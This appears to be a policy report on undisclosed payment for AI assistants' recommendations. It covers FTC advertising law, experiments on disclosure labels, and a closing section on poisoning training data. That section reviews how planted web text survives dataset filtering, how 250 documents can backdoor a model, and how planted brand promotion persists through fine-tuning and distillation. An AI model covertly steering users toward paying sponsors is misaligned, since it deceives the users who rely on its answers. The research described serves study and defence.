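In December 2015 the FTC's commissioners adopted a policy on native advertising, meaning ads made to look like the articles or posts around them. The policy, published in the Federal Register as *Enforcement Policy Statement on Deceptively Formatted Advertisements* (2016), explains how section 5 applies to an ad's format. An ad is deceptive if it misleads reasonable consumers about its "true nature or source" (quoted in Loeb & Loeb's *FTC Issues Enforcement Statement, Business Guide on Native Advertising*, 2015). An advertiser that disguises an ad as a news article cannot defend itself by showing that everything in the article is true. A label inside the article may also come too late, because the disguised headline has already persuaded the reader to click.

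As the FTC described it, the policy applies to messages that promote the benefits and attributes of goods and services, so it does not cover everything a company might pay for. The accompanying FTC guide for businesses gives the example of a running shoe maker that sponsors an article about beautiful vacation spots. The article is not an ad for the shoes because it does not promote them. General advice to buy a treadmill, paid for by the dominant treadmill maker, is harder to classify because it promotes a product that the payer sells but names no maker.

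The guide also advises advertisers to make sure the disclosure stays with a native ad when others republish it, for example in unpaid search results. An AI assistant that summarizes a sponsored article may repeat its claims without the disclosure. The advertiser cannot ensure that the assistant includes the disclosure, even by putting it in the headline and first sentence.

In a 2016 complaint, the FTC alleged that Lord & Taylor, a department store chain, had paid the fashion magazine *Nylon* for an online article and an Instagram post about a new clothing line. Lord & Taylor reviewed the post in advance but did not require the magazine to disclose the payment. It also gave 50 fashion influencers the same dress and paid them between $1,000 and $4,000 each to post pictures of themselves in it, all on the same weekend. The posts reached 11.4 million Instagram users, and the dress sold out.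 Lord & Taylor settled without paying a fine. It agreed to stop presenting paid material as independent and to monitor the influencers it hired. The FTC brought no case against the magazine.

A 2020 case more closely resembles a paid recommendation from a chatbot. LendEDU, a website that compared student loans and other financial products, described its information as objective and unbiased. The FTC alleged that it had sold higher rankings and ratings to the companies it compared. Every entry in a comparison table could be accurate and the table would still mislead readers about how the site chose the order. The same reasoning would apply to a developer that advertised its AI assistant as objective and then sold first place in its recommendations. LendEDU settled for $350,000, so no court ruled on the FTC's theory.

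### Brands, agencies, endorsers and platforms

The FTC's Endorsement Guides cover people and organizations that recommend someone else's product. Under the 2023 revision, these endorsers must disclose any material connection to the seller that the audience would not expect. A material connection is a tie that could change how much weight people give the endorsement, such as payment, a free product or a family relationship. The disclosure must be hard to miss and easy to understand.

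Several parties can be liable for the same hidden payment. The brand may be liable even when the endorser is not, and the FTC expects it to instruct its endorsers and monitor what they publish. The endorser may be liable too. An advertising agency, public relations firm or review broker may also be liable if it spreads endorsements that it knows or should know are deceptive, or hires endorsers who fail to make the necessary disclosures. The Guides set out no comparable duty for a platform that only carries the post. But when the FTC proposed revising the Guides in 2022, it warned social media platforms that some of their disclosure tools were inadequate and might expose the platforms to liability.

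The FTC's Endorsement Guides fill part of the gap that the radio law would leave. When an agency places paid praise for a client across the web, the Guides put the duty to disclose the payment on the client, the agency and the writers. Even if they all comply, a chatbot's user will learn of the payment only if the chatbot passes the disclosure on.

The FTC's 2024 rule on consumer reviews and testimonials is stricter but covers less. It prohibits businesses from writing, selling or buying reviews by people who do not exist or never used the product, including AI-written reviews. A business may not pay for consumer reviews on condition that they are positive, and disclosing the payment does not make it lawful. It also may not present a review site it controls as independent. The provisions on fake reviews exempt a platform that merely hosts what consumers write.

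A camera maker that published its own "independent" camera guide for assistants to find would probably violate this rule. If it instead paid for first place in someone else's guide, the provision on controlled sites would not apply, and the FTC would need to bring a section 5 case like the one against LendEDU. Assistants may also cite pages that earn a commission on sales. Under the Guides, the usual question for those pages is whether the site has disclosed its connection to the seller.

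The FTC has become more cautious about acting against companies whose tools other people might misuse. In 2024 it obtained a consent order against Rytr, whose AI writing tool could generate fake reviews. Andrew Ferguson, then a commissioner and now the FTC's chair, dissented. As Zweifel-Keegan recounts, the agency vacated the order by the end of 2025, after concluding that the case did not meet the requirements of section 5. That decision would do little to protect a developer that had itself taken money for recommendations.

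### What binds a company

A company that ignores a staff letter has not necessarily broken the law, whereas a company that violates the reviews rule has.

| Document | Issued by | Legal force |
|---|---|---|
| Section 5 of the FTC Act | Congress | Binds most businesses |
| Reviews rule (2024) | The Commission | Binds businesses; courts can impose civil penalties of more than $50,000 for each knowing violation |
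| Lord & Taylor and LendEDU orders | The Commission, after settlements | Bind only the parties named in them |
| Native advertising policy (2015) and Endorsement Guides (2023) | The Commission | Explain how it reads section 5; not binding in themselves |
| Search letters (2002 and 2013) | FTC staff | Give the staff's views; bind neither companies nor the Commission |

If a search engine marked paid results with pale shading and a tiny label, the FTC would have to prove that the page was likely to mislead users about something material. Citing the 2013 letter would not be enough. Under section 5 alone, the FTC also generally cannot fine a company for a first violation, and a 2021 Supreme Court decision made it harder for the agency to get consumers' money back. An AI developer that secretly sold recommendations might therefore face only an order to stop, with penalties if it did so again.

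### FTC statements on generative AI

In May 2023 Atleson, an FTC attorney, applied the agency's advice on search and native advertising to chatbots in *The Luring Test*, a post on the FTC's business blog. Atleson warned that people may trust a chatbot too readily because a machine seems impartial and because it talks like a person. Marketing Brew's *FTC continues to bang the drum about ‘unfair’ AI practices* (2023) reported the post as a reminder to make clear which parts of AI-generated content are ads. Atleson wrote that users should also know when a response steers them towards a product, website or service provider "because of a commercial relationship". This is broader than a rule about labeling ads, since it would cover a commission or a paid line in a system prompt even if nothing in the answer looked like advertising.

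It is unclear whether the post still represents the FTC's view. *Wired* reported in March 2025 that the agency had removed several years of business guidance from its website, including posts about AI. Removing a blog post does not change anyone's legal obligations, since the post had no legal force and section 5 is unchanged, but it does make the post a poor guide to what the current Commission would enforce.

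The Commission's main recent statement about steering AI answers concerns politics. In July 2026 it voted 2–0 to seek comments on its *Policy Statement Concerning the Suppression of Accuracy in Artificial Intelligence Systems* (2026), which President Trump had ordered in December 2025. The FTC argued that a developer may deceive consumers if it distorts its system's outputs to pursue undisclosed ideological objectives. It gave Colorado's AI law as an example of one that appears to push companies into doing so.

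The FTC argues that AI companies, through their marketing and the nature of the product, have led users to expect accurate and objective answers. On this theory, a company frustrates that expectation if it deliberately builds its system to pursue something else and does not tell users. Inside Privacy's *FTC Seeks Comment on Proposed Policy Statement Addressing AI Accuracy* (2026) describes the theory as covering "ideological or other objectives". If the theory holds for ideology, it should also hold for money, since a sponsor's sales are an obvious candidate for one of those other objectives.

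The theory could apply even when the payer is a government that wants a better reputation. The FTC does not normally police foreign propaganda, because section 5 concerns commerce, but here the developer would be making a deceptive claim to its customers about its own product.

The proposal would also require companies to disclose the system's other objectives repeatedly and conspicuously, as Reed Smith's *FTC proposes policy prohibiting deceptive steering of AI products and services* explains. A line in the terms of service would not be enough. The further the disclosure departs from what users expect, the more prominent it has to be, according to Consumer Finance Monitor's *FTC Takes Aim at AI Accuracy* (2026). A company that calls its assistant impartial but takes money from hotels would presumably need to show a notice on the screen where the assistant recommends those hotels.

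The 2026 proposal is narrower in one respect than Atleson's 2023 post, which was concerned with companies that steer people "deliberately or not". According to Frankfurt Kurnit's *FTC Seeks Comment on AI Accuracy Policy Statement* (2026), the proposal targets deliberate design choices and generally excludes errors that arise from technical limits. A developer that unknowingly trained its model on an agency's planted pages made no such choice, but one that knew about the pages and left them in would be harder to classify.

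Critics of the proposal disagree about how much of it to keep. In *Comment of Bilal Sayyed on the Federal Trade Commission's Proposed Policy Statement*, Sayyed (2026) agrees that consumers deserve to know when a system pursues objectives materially different from those they reasonably expect, but argues that the FTC must prove that a company implied its system had no such objectives. This would be hard to prove in a case about paid answers if the company had never promised independence and had openly carried advertising elsewhere in the product.

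The digital rights group EFF (2026) wants the FTC to withdraw the statement. It argues that the proposal exceeds the FTC's authority and would violate the First Amendment by making the agency the judge of which AI outputs are accurate. A rule limited to payments would avoid much of the First Amendment objection. The FTC would need to see a contract to decide whether a hotel chain paid for a recommendation, but it would not have to decide which hotel is best.

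The FTC does not appear to have issued a final version of the policy statement, and policy statements are normally the least binding form of agency guidance, as BCLP's *Ctrl Alt Deceive* (2026) points out. Ferguson said in September 2026 that existing consumer protection law applies to AI agents. The FTC reportedly opened an investigation of OpenAI, Anthropic and the evaluation group METR that month, but Zweifel-Keegan says it concerns the safety of agents and the handling of consumer data. No public FTC case appears to have dealt with undisclosed payment for an assistant's answers.

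## Experiments on whether people notice and use disclosure labels

In experiments with search results and sponsored articles, some readers never look at the label, and others look at it without understanding that someone paid. Readers who do understand may still choose no better than before. These findings cast doubt on the assumption behind the FTC's advice on labels, that people who see a clear label will realize they are looking at an ad and allow for it. Few experiments test more than one of these steps, so a label that does well on the step tested may still do readers little good.

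### Looking at a label without recognizing an ad

The University of Georgia's *Despite growth, native advertising is still difficult for consumers to recognize* describes two experiments that Bartosz Wojdynski and Nathaniel Evans ran with sponsored articles. In one, 242 people read two online stories, one of which was an ad quoting an executive of a made-up company. The ad came in 12 versions, combining four labels ("advertising", "sponsored by", "brand voice" and "presented by") with three positions on the page. Only 17 people, or 7%, identified it as advertising. Readers were seven times as likely to do so when the label said "advertising" or "sponsored" as when it used a vaguer phrase. That ratio rests on very few people. If half the readers saw each kind of wording, about 15 identified the ad with the clearer labels and 2 with the vaguer ones.

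In the other experiment, the researchers tracked readers' eyes. When the label was at the top of the page, 40% of readers looked at it, compared with 90% when it was in the middle and 60% when it was at the bottom. Yet only 17% of all readers identified the article as advertising, so many must have looked at the label without drawing that conclusion. Wojdynski and Evans found that differences in attention helped explain why some positions led to more recognition than others. The FTC wants readers to know about a payment before they start reading, but the label that drew the most attention was halfway down the page, where readers had already read half of the sales message.

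In *The Effects of Native Advertising Disclosure Format on Audience Perceptions*, Amazeen and Wojdynski (2017) used a larger and more representative sample of 800 US adults. Each participant saw a page from *The New York Times*, *The Wall Street Journal* or Vox with the same article about banking by smartphone. For most participants, the article was an ad from Bank of America. Its label varied in wording and prominence, and some versions included the bank's logo. Afterwards, 48% of participants said the page contained advertising, but only 9% of those who had read the sponsored version identified the article itself as an ad.

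Clearer labels helped readers recognize the ad. Compared with "partner content", the phrase "paid advertisement from" followed by the bank's name multiplied the odds of recognition by 3.66, and "sponsored content" multiplied them by about 3. A more prominent label roughly doubled the odds. The absolute gains were smaller than these multipliers suggest because so few readers recognized the ad to begin with. If 4% recognized it under the vaguest label, multiplying the odds by 3.66 would raise that to only about 13%.

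The measure was also demanding, since participants had to bring up the article without prompting. Some may have thought the question about advertising referred only to banners. An easier question produced a less discouraging result. In an experiment, Hoofnagle and Meleshinsky showed 598 internet users a blog with a promotional article labeled "sponsored content", and 27% thought a reporter or editor had written it. The other 73% didn't necessarily recognize it as an ad, but the result suggests that some readers know more than they mention unprompted.

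Publishers have a reason to keep labels weak. In Amazeen and Wojdynski's experiment, people who recognized the ad rated the publisher's credibility 3.9 out of 7 on average, compared with 4.5 among those who did not. Recognition may not explain the whole difference, because the experiment did not assign who would recognize the ad, and those who did were younger, better educated and warmer towards journalism in general. Amazeen and Wojdynski also cite evidence that some publishers had toned down their labels after advertisers complained that the ads were too recognizable.

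The FTC commissioned its own test, in which researchers showed 48 people pages from search engines and online magazines, some in their original form and some with clearer labels (Johnson, Jansen and colleagues, *Analyzing Advertising Labels*, 2018). The researchers moved labels to just above or to the left of the ads, darkened the text, added borders or background colors, and replaced terms such as "Brand Publishing" with "Ad" or "Advertisement" (DWT, *FTC Issues Staff Report on Consumer Recognition of Paid Advertising*, 2018). They judged ad recognition by what participants said, where they looked, how they moved the mouse and how they answered interview questions.

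Lew and Raval (2026) report in *User Interaction with Digital Platforms* that the redesign raised ad recognition from 47% to 68%. The FTC concluded that commonsense changes of this kind could greatly improve recognition, but people still missed about a third of the ads after the redesign. The study also cannot show which change mattered, because the researchers made them together. Some participants thought any search result that promoted a business was an ad, so they would score well on real ads even without reading the labels.

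Participants spent 21% less time looking at the ads after the redesign. FTC economists Lew and Raval link this to people knowing they were looking at ads. DWT, a law firm, reports that the drop was not correlated with better recognition and that the study could not identify its cause. A clearer layout may just be quicker to read, so the drop is weak evidence that people used the labels to decide what to ignore.

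### What "sponsored" means to people

Many people who read the word "sponsored" do not know that it means an ad. In a 2003 study of search engines, one participant said that it "sounds like charity". In online surveys by Franklyn and Hyman, cited in Sahni and Nair's *Native Advertising, Sponsorship Disclosure and Consumer Deception* (2016), only 42% of participants in one round and 36% in another understood the difference between sponsored and unsponsored search results. In a test published in 2017, 37% of respondents thought native ads were paid content, compared with 81% for ordinary ads. Modest changes to the labels narrowed the gap but did not close it.

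Edelman and Gilchrist (2012), in *Advertising Disclosures*, tested whether plainer ad labels changed what people did. They asked participants to find shops that sold a particular inflatable mattress and then to look up treatments for leukemia, in a browser window the researchers controlled. The search results were real, but the software changed the ad label to "Paid Advertisement" for some participants, while others saw "Sponsored links" or "Ads". The researchers analyzed the clicks of 449 of the 723 people who finished the tasks.

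People clicked an estimated 25% fewer ads when the label was "Paid Advertisement" than when it was "Sponsored links", and 27% fewer than when it was "Ads". The "Paid Advertisement" label made the most difference to people without a college degree and those with little experience of the internet. It also seems to have improved understanding. In a follow-up survey with 233 usable responses, people who had seen it reported more accurately how many ads they had clicked. Merely scaring people away from ads would not obviously have made their reports more accurate.

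The size of the effect is much less certain than these percentages suggest. Before adjustment, people clicked an average of 1.90 ads with "Paid Advertisement", 2.31 with "Sponsored links" and 1.99 with "Ads". Those averages imply that "Paid Advertisement" reduced clicks by 18% compared with "Sponsored links" and 4% compared with "Ads". The larger estimates come from regressions that adjust for characteristics such as age, education and income. When labels are assigned at random, such adjustments should not usually change the estimate so much. Edelman and Gilchrist also left out the heaviest clickers, which removed 13 people from the "Paid Advertisement" group but only 3 from the "Sponsored links" group. That imbalance could by itself make the "Paid Advertisement" group appear to click less.

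A fall in ad clicks also does not show that people chose better, because someone looking for a mattress may find a good shop through an ad. The experiment did not record whether participants who saw the clearer label found cheaper shops or more reliable medical information.

### Clear labels and useful ads

The largest experiment on labels found little harm from the labels companies normally use. In 2014 Sahni and Nair worked with Zomato, a restaurant-search company, to vary the ads in its Android app for 265,975 users in large cities in South Asia and the Middle East. The ads featured 622 restaurants over about six weeks. The app randomly assigned each user to one of six groups for the whole experiment. Sahni and Nair recorded whether users opened the advertised restaurant's page and whether they called it through the app.

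| What the user saw | Opened the restaurant's page | Called the restaurant |
|---|---|---|
| No ad | 0.83% | 0.030% |
| Ad with no label | 1.10% | 0.031% |
| Ad labeled "Ad" | 1.15% | 0.068% |
| Ad labeled "Sponsored" | 1.17% | 0.052% |
| "Ad" label and a bright highlight | 1.14% | 0.047% |
| "Sponsored" label and a bright highlight | 1.26% | 0.058% |

Users who saw ordinary labels called at a rate closer to that of users who saw highlighted labels, which made the ad almost impossible to miss, than to that of users who saw no label. Calls were about half as common without a label as with an ordinary one, while the difference between ordinary and highlighted labels was small enough to be chance. This is the pattern to expect if ordinary labels inform people, and Sahni and Nair concluded that there was no evidence of deception under them.

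That conclusion is tentative because calls were rare, and each group's rate depends on a few dozen of them at most. Highlighting changed the call rate by an estimated −0.009 percentage points, with a standard error of 0.0087 points. The 95% interval runs from a fall of about 0.026 points to a rise of about 0.008. Relative to the 0.060% average for the two ordinary labels, that is a range from a fall of more than 40% to a rise of about 13%. The experiment found no sign that ordinary labels misled people, but it could easily have missed a substantial effect.

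More surprisingly, labels helped the advertisers. An unlabeled ad brought more people to a restaurant's page but hardly any additional calls. Nair (2016) suggests that people treat advertising as a signal of quality, because a new business that spends heavily on ads presumably expects customers to like what it sells. The signal works only if people know that the business paid for the ad. Users' behavior after seeing an ad also fits this theory. About 85% of those who reached a restaurant's page by clicking its ad then looked at other restaurants, compared with 73% of those who arrived through an ordinary listing. Most of the additional calls came from people who had seen the ad and later reached the restaurant through its unpaid listing. Stanford GSB (2018) quotes Sahni as saying that advertising seems to work through exposure, even when people do not click.

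These ads were also unusually useful. Users were already looking for a restaurant, the ads matched their location and the type of service they wanted, and they could see alternatives with one tap. Sahni and Nair warn that people may react differently to sponsored articles on news sites. The experiment also recorded only which restaurants people called, not whether they liked the food.

Sahni and Zhang (2020), in *Are Consumers Averse to Sponsored Messages?*, asked whether people are better off with fewer search ads. In an experiment on 3.3 million US users, a search engine made ads less prominent for some and left them unchanged for the rest. People who saw less advertising used the search engine less, especially if they also used rival engines. Newer websites lost traffic, and the newest tenth lost 10%. Sahni and Zhang's explanation is that a search engine knows little about new sites, so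 their ads can supply information the ranking lacks.

People who have a choice of search engines and gradually leave the one with fewer ads probably found the ads useful. But the experiment changed how much advertising people saw, not how well they could identify it, so it supports showing relevant ads but provides little evidence about whether to label them.

In research reported by Columbia Business School, sponsored electronics listings did worse than the unpaid listings they displaced, while sponsored clothes and shoes did better. Kinshuk Jerath attributes the difference to the information the shopping site already has. The site can rank televisions well by screen size and resolution, so a paid listing is likely to push a better match down the page. With clothes, the seller may have better information than the site about what will appeal. At another online marketplace, replacing the sponsored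 listings at the top of the page with unpaid ones was estimated to raise clicks by about 30% and bookings per click by about 40%.

*A Meta-Analysis of the Effects of Disclosing Sponsored Content* (Eisend and colleagues, 2020) pooled about 60 papers on a broader range of sponsored material, including product placements and sponsored articles. On average, disclosure made people more likely to recognize advertising and resist it, and lowered their opinion of the brand and the source. This is compatible with the restaurant results, since a reader who expected independent journalism may resent finding an ad, while someone looking for dinner may be glad of another option. Most of the pooled experiments measured attitudes, and a lower opinion of a brand doesn't necessarily lead to a better decision.

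### Advisers who disclose a conflict

A disclosure can leave people worse off if it changes how the adviser behaves. Cain, Loewenstein and Moore (2005) demonstrated this in *The Dirt on Coming Clean* by asking students to guess the value of coins in a jar. The guessers saw each jar briefly from a distance and earned more for accurate guesses. Their advisers could examine the jar up close and suggested a value. Some advisers earned more when the guess was accurate, and others when it was high. Only some of the guessers whose advisers were paid for high guesses were told about that incentive.

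Advisers who wanted accurate guesses suggested about $16.50 on average. Those who wanted high guesses suggested about $20 when their incentive was secret and about $24 when the guesser knew of it. Guessers went about $3 below the advice without disclosure and about $6 below it with disclosure. Because disclosure increased the advisers' exaggeration by about $4 but the guessers' discount by only about $3, the average guess rose from about $17 to about $18.

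Cain, Loewenstein and Moore give two explanations for the advisers' behavior. Advisers who expect clients to discount what they say can exaggerate to compensate. They may also feel freer to exaggerate once the client has had fair warning. Clients have trouble correcting for this because they know which way the advice leans but not how far. A client who has heard "$24" also tends to start from that figure and adjust too little.

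Another experiment suggests that some people follow advice more readily after a disclosure, even though they trust it less. *The Burden of Disclosure* (Sah, Loewenstein and Cain, 2013) found that people felt pressure to comply because turning down the advice would imply they thought the adviser was corrupt. The pressure eased when the disclosure came from someone else or when people could decide in private.

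Later work found conditions in which disclosure works better. Church and Kuang (2009) found that disclosure reduced bias when clients could also penalize advisers. Sah and Loewenstein (2014) let advisers choose whether to accept a conflict of interest, and more of them declined when they would have to disclose it. Sah (2019) found that disclosure could reduce bias where professional norms put the client first, apparently because it reminded advisers of those norms. In the jar experiment, by contrast, advisers could not refuse the conflict, had no professional duty to the guesser and had no future business to lose.

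A company that sells recommendations in an AI assistant can refuse the money, and users who feel cheated can leave if they find out. But the company could also respond to a label by steering users harder, since it would know that they were discounting the labeled answers. To detect this, an auditor would need to check not only that the label is present but also whether payments affected the answers more after the company introduced it.

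### How advertisers hide the disclosure

Researchers usually test labels they designed to be readable, but web readers also encounter disclosures that someone has deliberately hidden. In *Paid to Look Like Truth*, Papadogiannakis, Papadopoulos and colleagues (2026) looked for advertorials, which are ads written to resemble news articles or other editorial content. They visited 450 news sites popular in 59 countries, using connections in the United States and two EU locations. Over five months, they collected 186,000 web addresses that ads led to.

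To pick out the worst pages, they used software to find those that were built like advertorials and had suspicious web domains, according to outside security and reputation services. They found more than 10,000 instances, and one in three of the news sites carried ads leading to such pages. The sites included well-known outlets such as CNN and *The Guardian*. About 44% of the advertorials dealt with sensitive topics such as health products and supplements. Visitors from the United States encountered 2.5 times as many distinct advertorial domains as visitors from the EU.

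Many of these pages had a legal disclaimer, but small type, faint colors or its position on the page, often in the footer, made it hard to read. The disclaimers also tended to use more complicated language than the text around them.

The figures do not describe all sponsored journalism. The news sites displayed the ads, but the advertorials were on other companies' sites, and Papadogiannakis and colleagues did not study sponsored articles that an outlet publishes as its own. Their method also selected for suspicious pages, so poor disclosures were to be expected. The findings still show that a rule which only requires a disclosure somewhere on the page is easy to evade. Pale type does not hide a disclaimer from an AI system that reads the page's text, so the system could in principle find the disclaimer and pass it on in ordinary words. Whether it does so depends on how its developer built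 it.

### From a page to a conversation

None of these experiments tested chatbots, though other researchers have since studied how people react to sponsored chatbot answers. The findings about wording are the most likely to carry over. People who don't know that "sponsored" means an advertiser paid are unlikely to understand the word better when a chatbot uses it. A sentence such as "Hotel X paid for this recommendation" would avoid the ambiguity and name the payer.

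The results on position are harder to apply to chatbots. Readers of a web page may skip a label at the top because they take it for part of the site's design, but a chatbot's answer usually has less around it to skip. A notice beside the recommendation would resemble the label in the middle of an article, which most people looked at. Someone listening to a spoken answer can't overlook a notice at the start the way a reader can, but may forget it before hearing the recommendation.

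The reassuring results from search depend heavily on people being able to look at alternatives. Most Zomato users who clicked an ad went on to other restaurants. An assistant that recommends one restaurant, or books a table without showing a list, removes the chance to compare, which may have protected those users. The signaling argument also doesn't support secret payment, because users can't infer anything from a payment they don't know about.

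These experiments also didn't measure how people respond to a label they see repeatedly. Amazeen and Wojdynski tested a single article, and Sahni and Nair analyzed each user's first eligible ad. If a developer attached a notice to every answer while a paid line was in the system prompt, the same person might see it thousands of times, and could either learn what it means or stop noticing it.

The experiments also tested labels on particular ads, not notices about a payment that only made certain sentences more likely. A user who reads "advertisers may have influenced this answer" is in much the same position as the students with the jar, who knew the advice leaned high but not by how much. A more useful notice might say that payment raised a hotel's chance of being recommended from 20% to 35%. The developer would first have to measure that effect, and someone would still have to test whether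 knowing the number helps users make better choices.

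## Experiments on planting text in training data

A company that pays to put text about its products into a model's training data benefits only if the text reaches the developer's dataset, the model learns from it, and the effect lasts through fine-tuning. Researchers have tested all three steps by planting text themselves, which they call data poisoning because most of them are studying attacks on models. Many of their experiments taught a model to produce nonsense after a secret phrase, a result that is easy to measure but of little use to a would-be sponsor. Only some taught a model to favor a brand or a government.

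### Getting text into the dataset

Carlini, Jagielski and colleagues (2023) showed in *Poisoning Web-Scale Training Datasets is Practical* that outsiders could cheaply have altered parts of ten popular datasets. Several of these were lists of web addresses with captions, and each developer downloaded the pictures separately. Some of the websites' domain names had expired, so anyone who bought them could have supplied different pictures. For $60, a buyer could have controlled 0.01% of either of two datasets with hundreds of millions of images. The copies of Wikipedia that developers download could also preserve an edit even if volunteers removed it minutes later.

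Carlini and colleagues warned the datasets' maintainers, and six of the ten adopted checks that reveal whether a file has changed. The $60 price is therefore out of date. It also measured only the cost of access to the data, not what a model would have learned from the altered pictures.

Developers of language models get much of their text from Common Crawl, a public archive that releases a new collection of about 2 billion web pages roughly once a month. Anyone can publish a page that its crawler may copy, but developers discard most of what they download. In *Pretraining Data Can Be Poisoned through Computational Propaganda*, Graf, Hajishirzi and colleagues (2026) estimated how much planted text would survive this filtering if someone posted it as comments on other people's web pages. They replaced the comments in archived pages with their own text, without posting anything on real sites,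 and ran the pages through the published software that prepares data for Olmo, a family of open models.

Of the 181,857 pages scanned, 3.4% had comments. The software that extracts a page's text kept the planted comment 71.9% of the time. Filters for layout, language and quality then passed 5.5% of the remaining pages. Multiplying the three rates gives 0.13%, so getting 250 planted pages into the finished dataset would mean trying about 190,000 pages. Only about 6,500 comments would be posted, because most of those pages would have no comments section.

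The filters did little to single out the planted text. Pages with their original comments passed 7.2% of the time, which Graf and colleagues did not consider significantly different from the rate for pages with planted comments. The filters judge whole pages, so a promotional comment is more likely to pass if it appears under a well-written article.

Graf and colleagues point out that 0.13% of documents is more than Wikipedia's 0.067% share of the Olmo dataset. The 0.13% figure is an upper limit, since it assumes that someone comments on every page in the archive that has comments. The planted comments also averaged only 38 words, so their share of the text would be much smaller than their share of the documents. Many sites also require commenters to register. In a separate count, only 23% of pages with comments accepted them without an account.

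Ordinary web ads do not get into this kind of dataset. Graf and colleagues examined more than a million ad slots in Common Crawl and found no text ads, because a slot usually stays empty until a browser opens the page. They did not test sponsored articles, which are usually part of the page's own text and so should get into the dataset about as easily as any other article on the same site.

### What 250 documents can do

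The best-known number in this research comes from *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples* (Souly, Rando and colleagues, October 2025), a study by the AI developer Anthropic, the UK government's AI Security Institute and the Alan Turing Institute, Britain's national institute for data science and AI. The researchers trained 72 models from scratch, ranging from 600 million to 13 billion parameters, the adjustable numbers that store what a model has learned. They mixed 100, 250 or 500 planted documents into each model's training data. Each document contained a trigger phrase followed by random gibberish.

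Models of every size learned to produce gibberish after the trigger phrase, and otherwise behaved normally, when their training data included 250 planted documents. None did so reliably with 100. The largest models were trained on more than 20 times as much clean text as the smallest but needed no more planted documents. The 250 documents made up 0.00016% of the largest models' training text.

The planted behavior was gibberish after a trigger phrase, not a preference for a brand, and the difference probably matters a great deal. A made-up trigger phrase appears almost nowhere else, so the planted documents are nearly all the training data that contains it. A well-known camera brand appears in many reviews, and planted praise would have to compete with them. The sponsor also needs to influence people who ask ordinary questions and will never type a secret phrase. Anthropic says it is unclear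 whether the pattern holds for larger models or more complex behavior.

Souly and colleagues did not test whether the planted behavior would survive the fine-tuning that turns a model into a chatbot. In a related experiment, they taught a model to switch from English to German after a trigger. The effect slowly weakened as they continued training the model on clean text.

Later work suggests that 250 documents is not a fixed threshold. *A Solvable Theory of Pre-training Data Poisoning* (2026) showed in experiments that a model's sensitivity to planted text depends on its size and on how far its training has progressed. The largest models in the 250-document study were also trained on only about 260 billion tokens (words or pieces of words). *Gaperon* (2025), a report on a family of French and English models, notes that poisoning remained largely unexplored in realistic training runs, which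 use trillions of tokens.

### Brand preferences before and after fine-tuning

In *Persistent Pre-Training Poisoning of LLMs* (2024), Zhang, Rando and colleagues had already tried something closer to what a sponsor wants. They planted conversations, with no trigger phrase, in which an assistant always preferred one product to its rival, such as HP printers to Epson. The planted text made up 0.1% of the pretraining data, and the preference was still measurable after they fine-tuned the models as chatbots.

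The models were trained on 100 billion tokens, so 0.1% is 100 million tokens, about 240 times as many as the 250 documents contained. "Measurable" effects also include ones too small to be worth paying for.

Graf and colleagues give a better idea of the size of the effect. They planted praise for one company in each of three pairs: Citroën and Renault, Boeing and Airbus, and Pfizer and Moderna. They checked how often a model gave a higher probability to a statement favoring the promoted company than to the same statement with the names swapped. The table shows the change, in percentage points, compared with a model of the same size trained without planted text.

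| Model size | Planted share of training text | Before fine-tuning | After fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|---|
| 65 million parameters | 0.001% | +3.0 | +1.8 |
| 65 million parameters | 0.1% | +18.6 | +7.4 |
| 1.3 billion parameters | 0.001% | +11.2 | +2.3 |
| 1.3 billion parameters | 0.1% | +19.0 | +2.6 |

Fine-tuning on clean examples removed most of the effect, especially in the larger model. The effect that remained in that model may be partly chance, since the researchers used only 20 test questions for each pair of companies. The planted text in the table was also formatted as a conversation between a user and an assistant, which a developer could easily filter out. Graf and colleagues then removed the labels and left plain prose, which is what a paid web page would normally contain. The 1.3-billion-parameter model again developed a strong preference in pretraining, but after fine-tuning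 the change was −0.3 points.

For the 1.3-billion-parameter model, the smallest dose, 0.001% of the training text, was about 520,000 tokens, slightly more than the 420,000 in the 250 documents of the other study. A similar amount of text reliably produced gibberish in that study, but in this one it moved a brand preference by about 11 points, and by about 2 after fine-tuning. The models and training methods differed, so the comparison is rough, but it gives a sponsor little reason to expect much from 250 flattering pages.

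Later training can also undo behavior planted during fine-tuning. In *Sequential Data Poisoning in LLM Post-Training* (2026), researchers planted a hidden behavior in the first stage of fine-tuning, and then deactivated it by training the models on clean comparisons of better and worse answers. That behavior was a response to a trigger, however. A mild preference for a brand might last longer because the clean examples may never mention the brand.

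Cleaning training data works less well against planted praise than against planted gibberish. Some developers have a model rewrite web pages in better prose before training on them. When Graf and colleagues did this to planted pages, gibberish survived in 1.2% of them and claims that one company was better than another survived in 65.3%. Rewriting removes gibberish because it is bad writing, but fluent praise, such as a sentence about the comfort of a Citroën, doesn't need fixing.

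### Promotion planted in fine-tuning data

A sponsor needs far less text if it can reach the fine-tuning data. Chaudhari, Hayes and colleagues (2025), in *Cascading Adversarial Bias from Injection to Distillation in Language Models*, studied a dishonest contractor who slips promotional examples into the data a developer has ordered. They fine-tuned a model on 10,000 examples, 25 of which summarized product reviews and also recommended Gibble, a company invented to play the sponsor. When summarizing a complaint about glass that was too thin, the fine-tuned model might suggest looking for an alternative on Gibble's shopping site.

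The model promoted Gibble in 69.4% of its review summaries and never in other tasks. It scored about the same as a clean model on general knowledge tests, so a developer who checked only those scores would not notice the promotion.

Chaudhari and colleagues then used this model as a teacher in distillation, a common technique in which developers train a smaller student model on a larger model's answers because the student is cheaper to run. The student promoted Gibble in 76.9% of review summaries. The difference from the teacher could be chance, since results varied by several points between runs. In another version, they spread 50 promotional examples across many tasks. On kinds of tasks neither model had trained on, the teacher mentioned Gibble in 5.6% of answers and the student in 33.4%, a difference much harder to attribute to chance.

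The student's developer received the teacher's answers but never the 25 planted examples the teacher had learned from. If contractors had to report payments, the teacher's developer would learn of them but the student's would not. To inform the student's developer, the rule would also have to make companies that sell or share a model's answers pass the information on, as suppliers of radio programs must.

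These rates are probably close to the highest a sponsor could expect. Gibble doesn't exist, so the models had learned nothing about it that the promotion had to override. In the main experiment, the researchers tested the models right after the training that contained the promotion, whereas a commercial developer might add further rounds of training on clean data.

Filtering fine-tuning data for brand names would not necessarily remove planted favoritism. In *Phantom Transfer*, Draganov, Dur and colleagues (2026) planted favorable sentiment toward targets such as the United Kingdom in fine-tuning data, and no filter they tried reliably removed it. The strength of the effect depended on the planted share of the data rather than the number of planted examples. *Tracing Subliminal Learning Through Pretraining* (2026) examines a related effect, in which a student model picks up its teacher model's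 preferences from data that never mentions them. It found that the two models do not need to share a design or a pretraining dataset.

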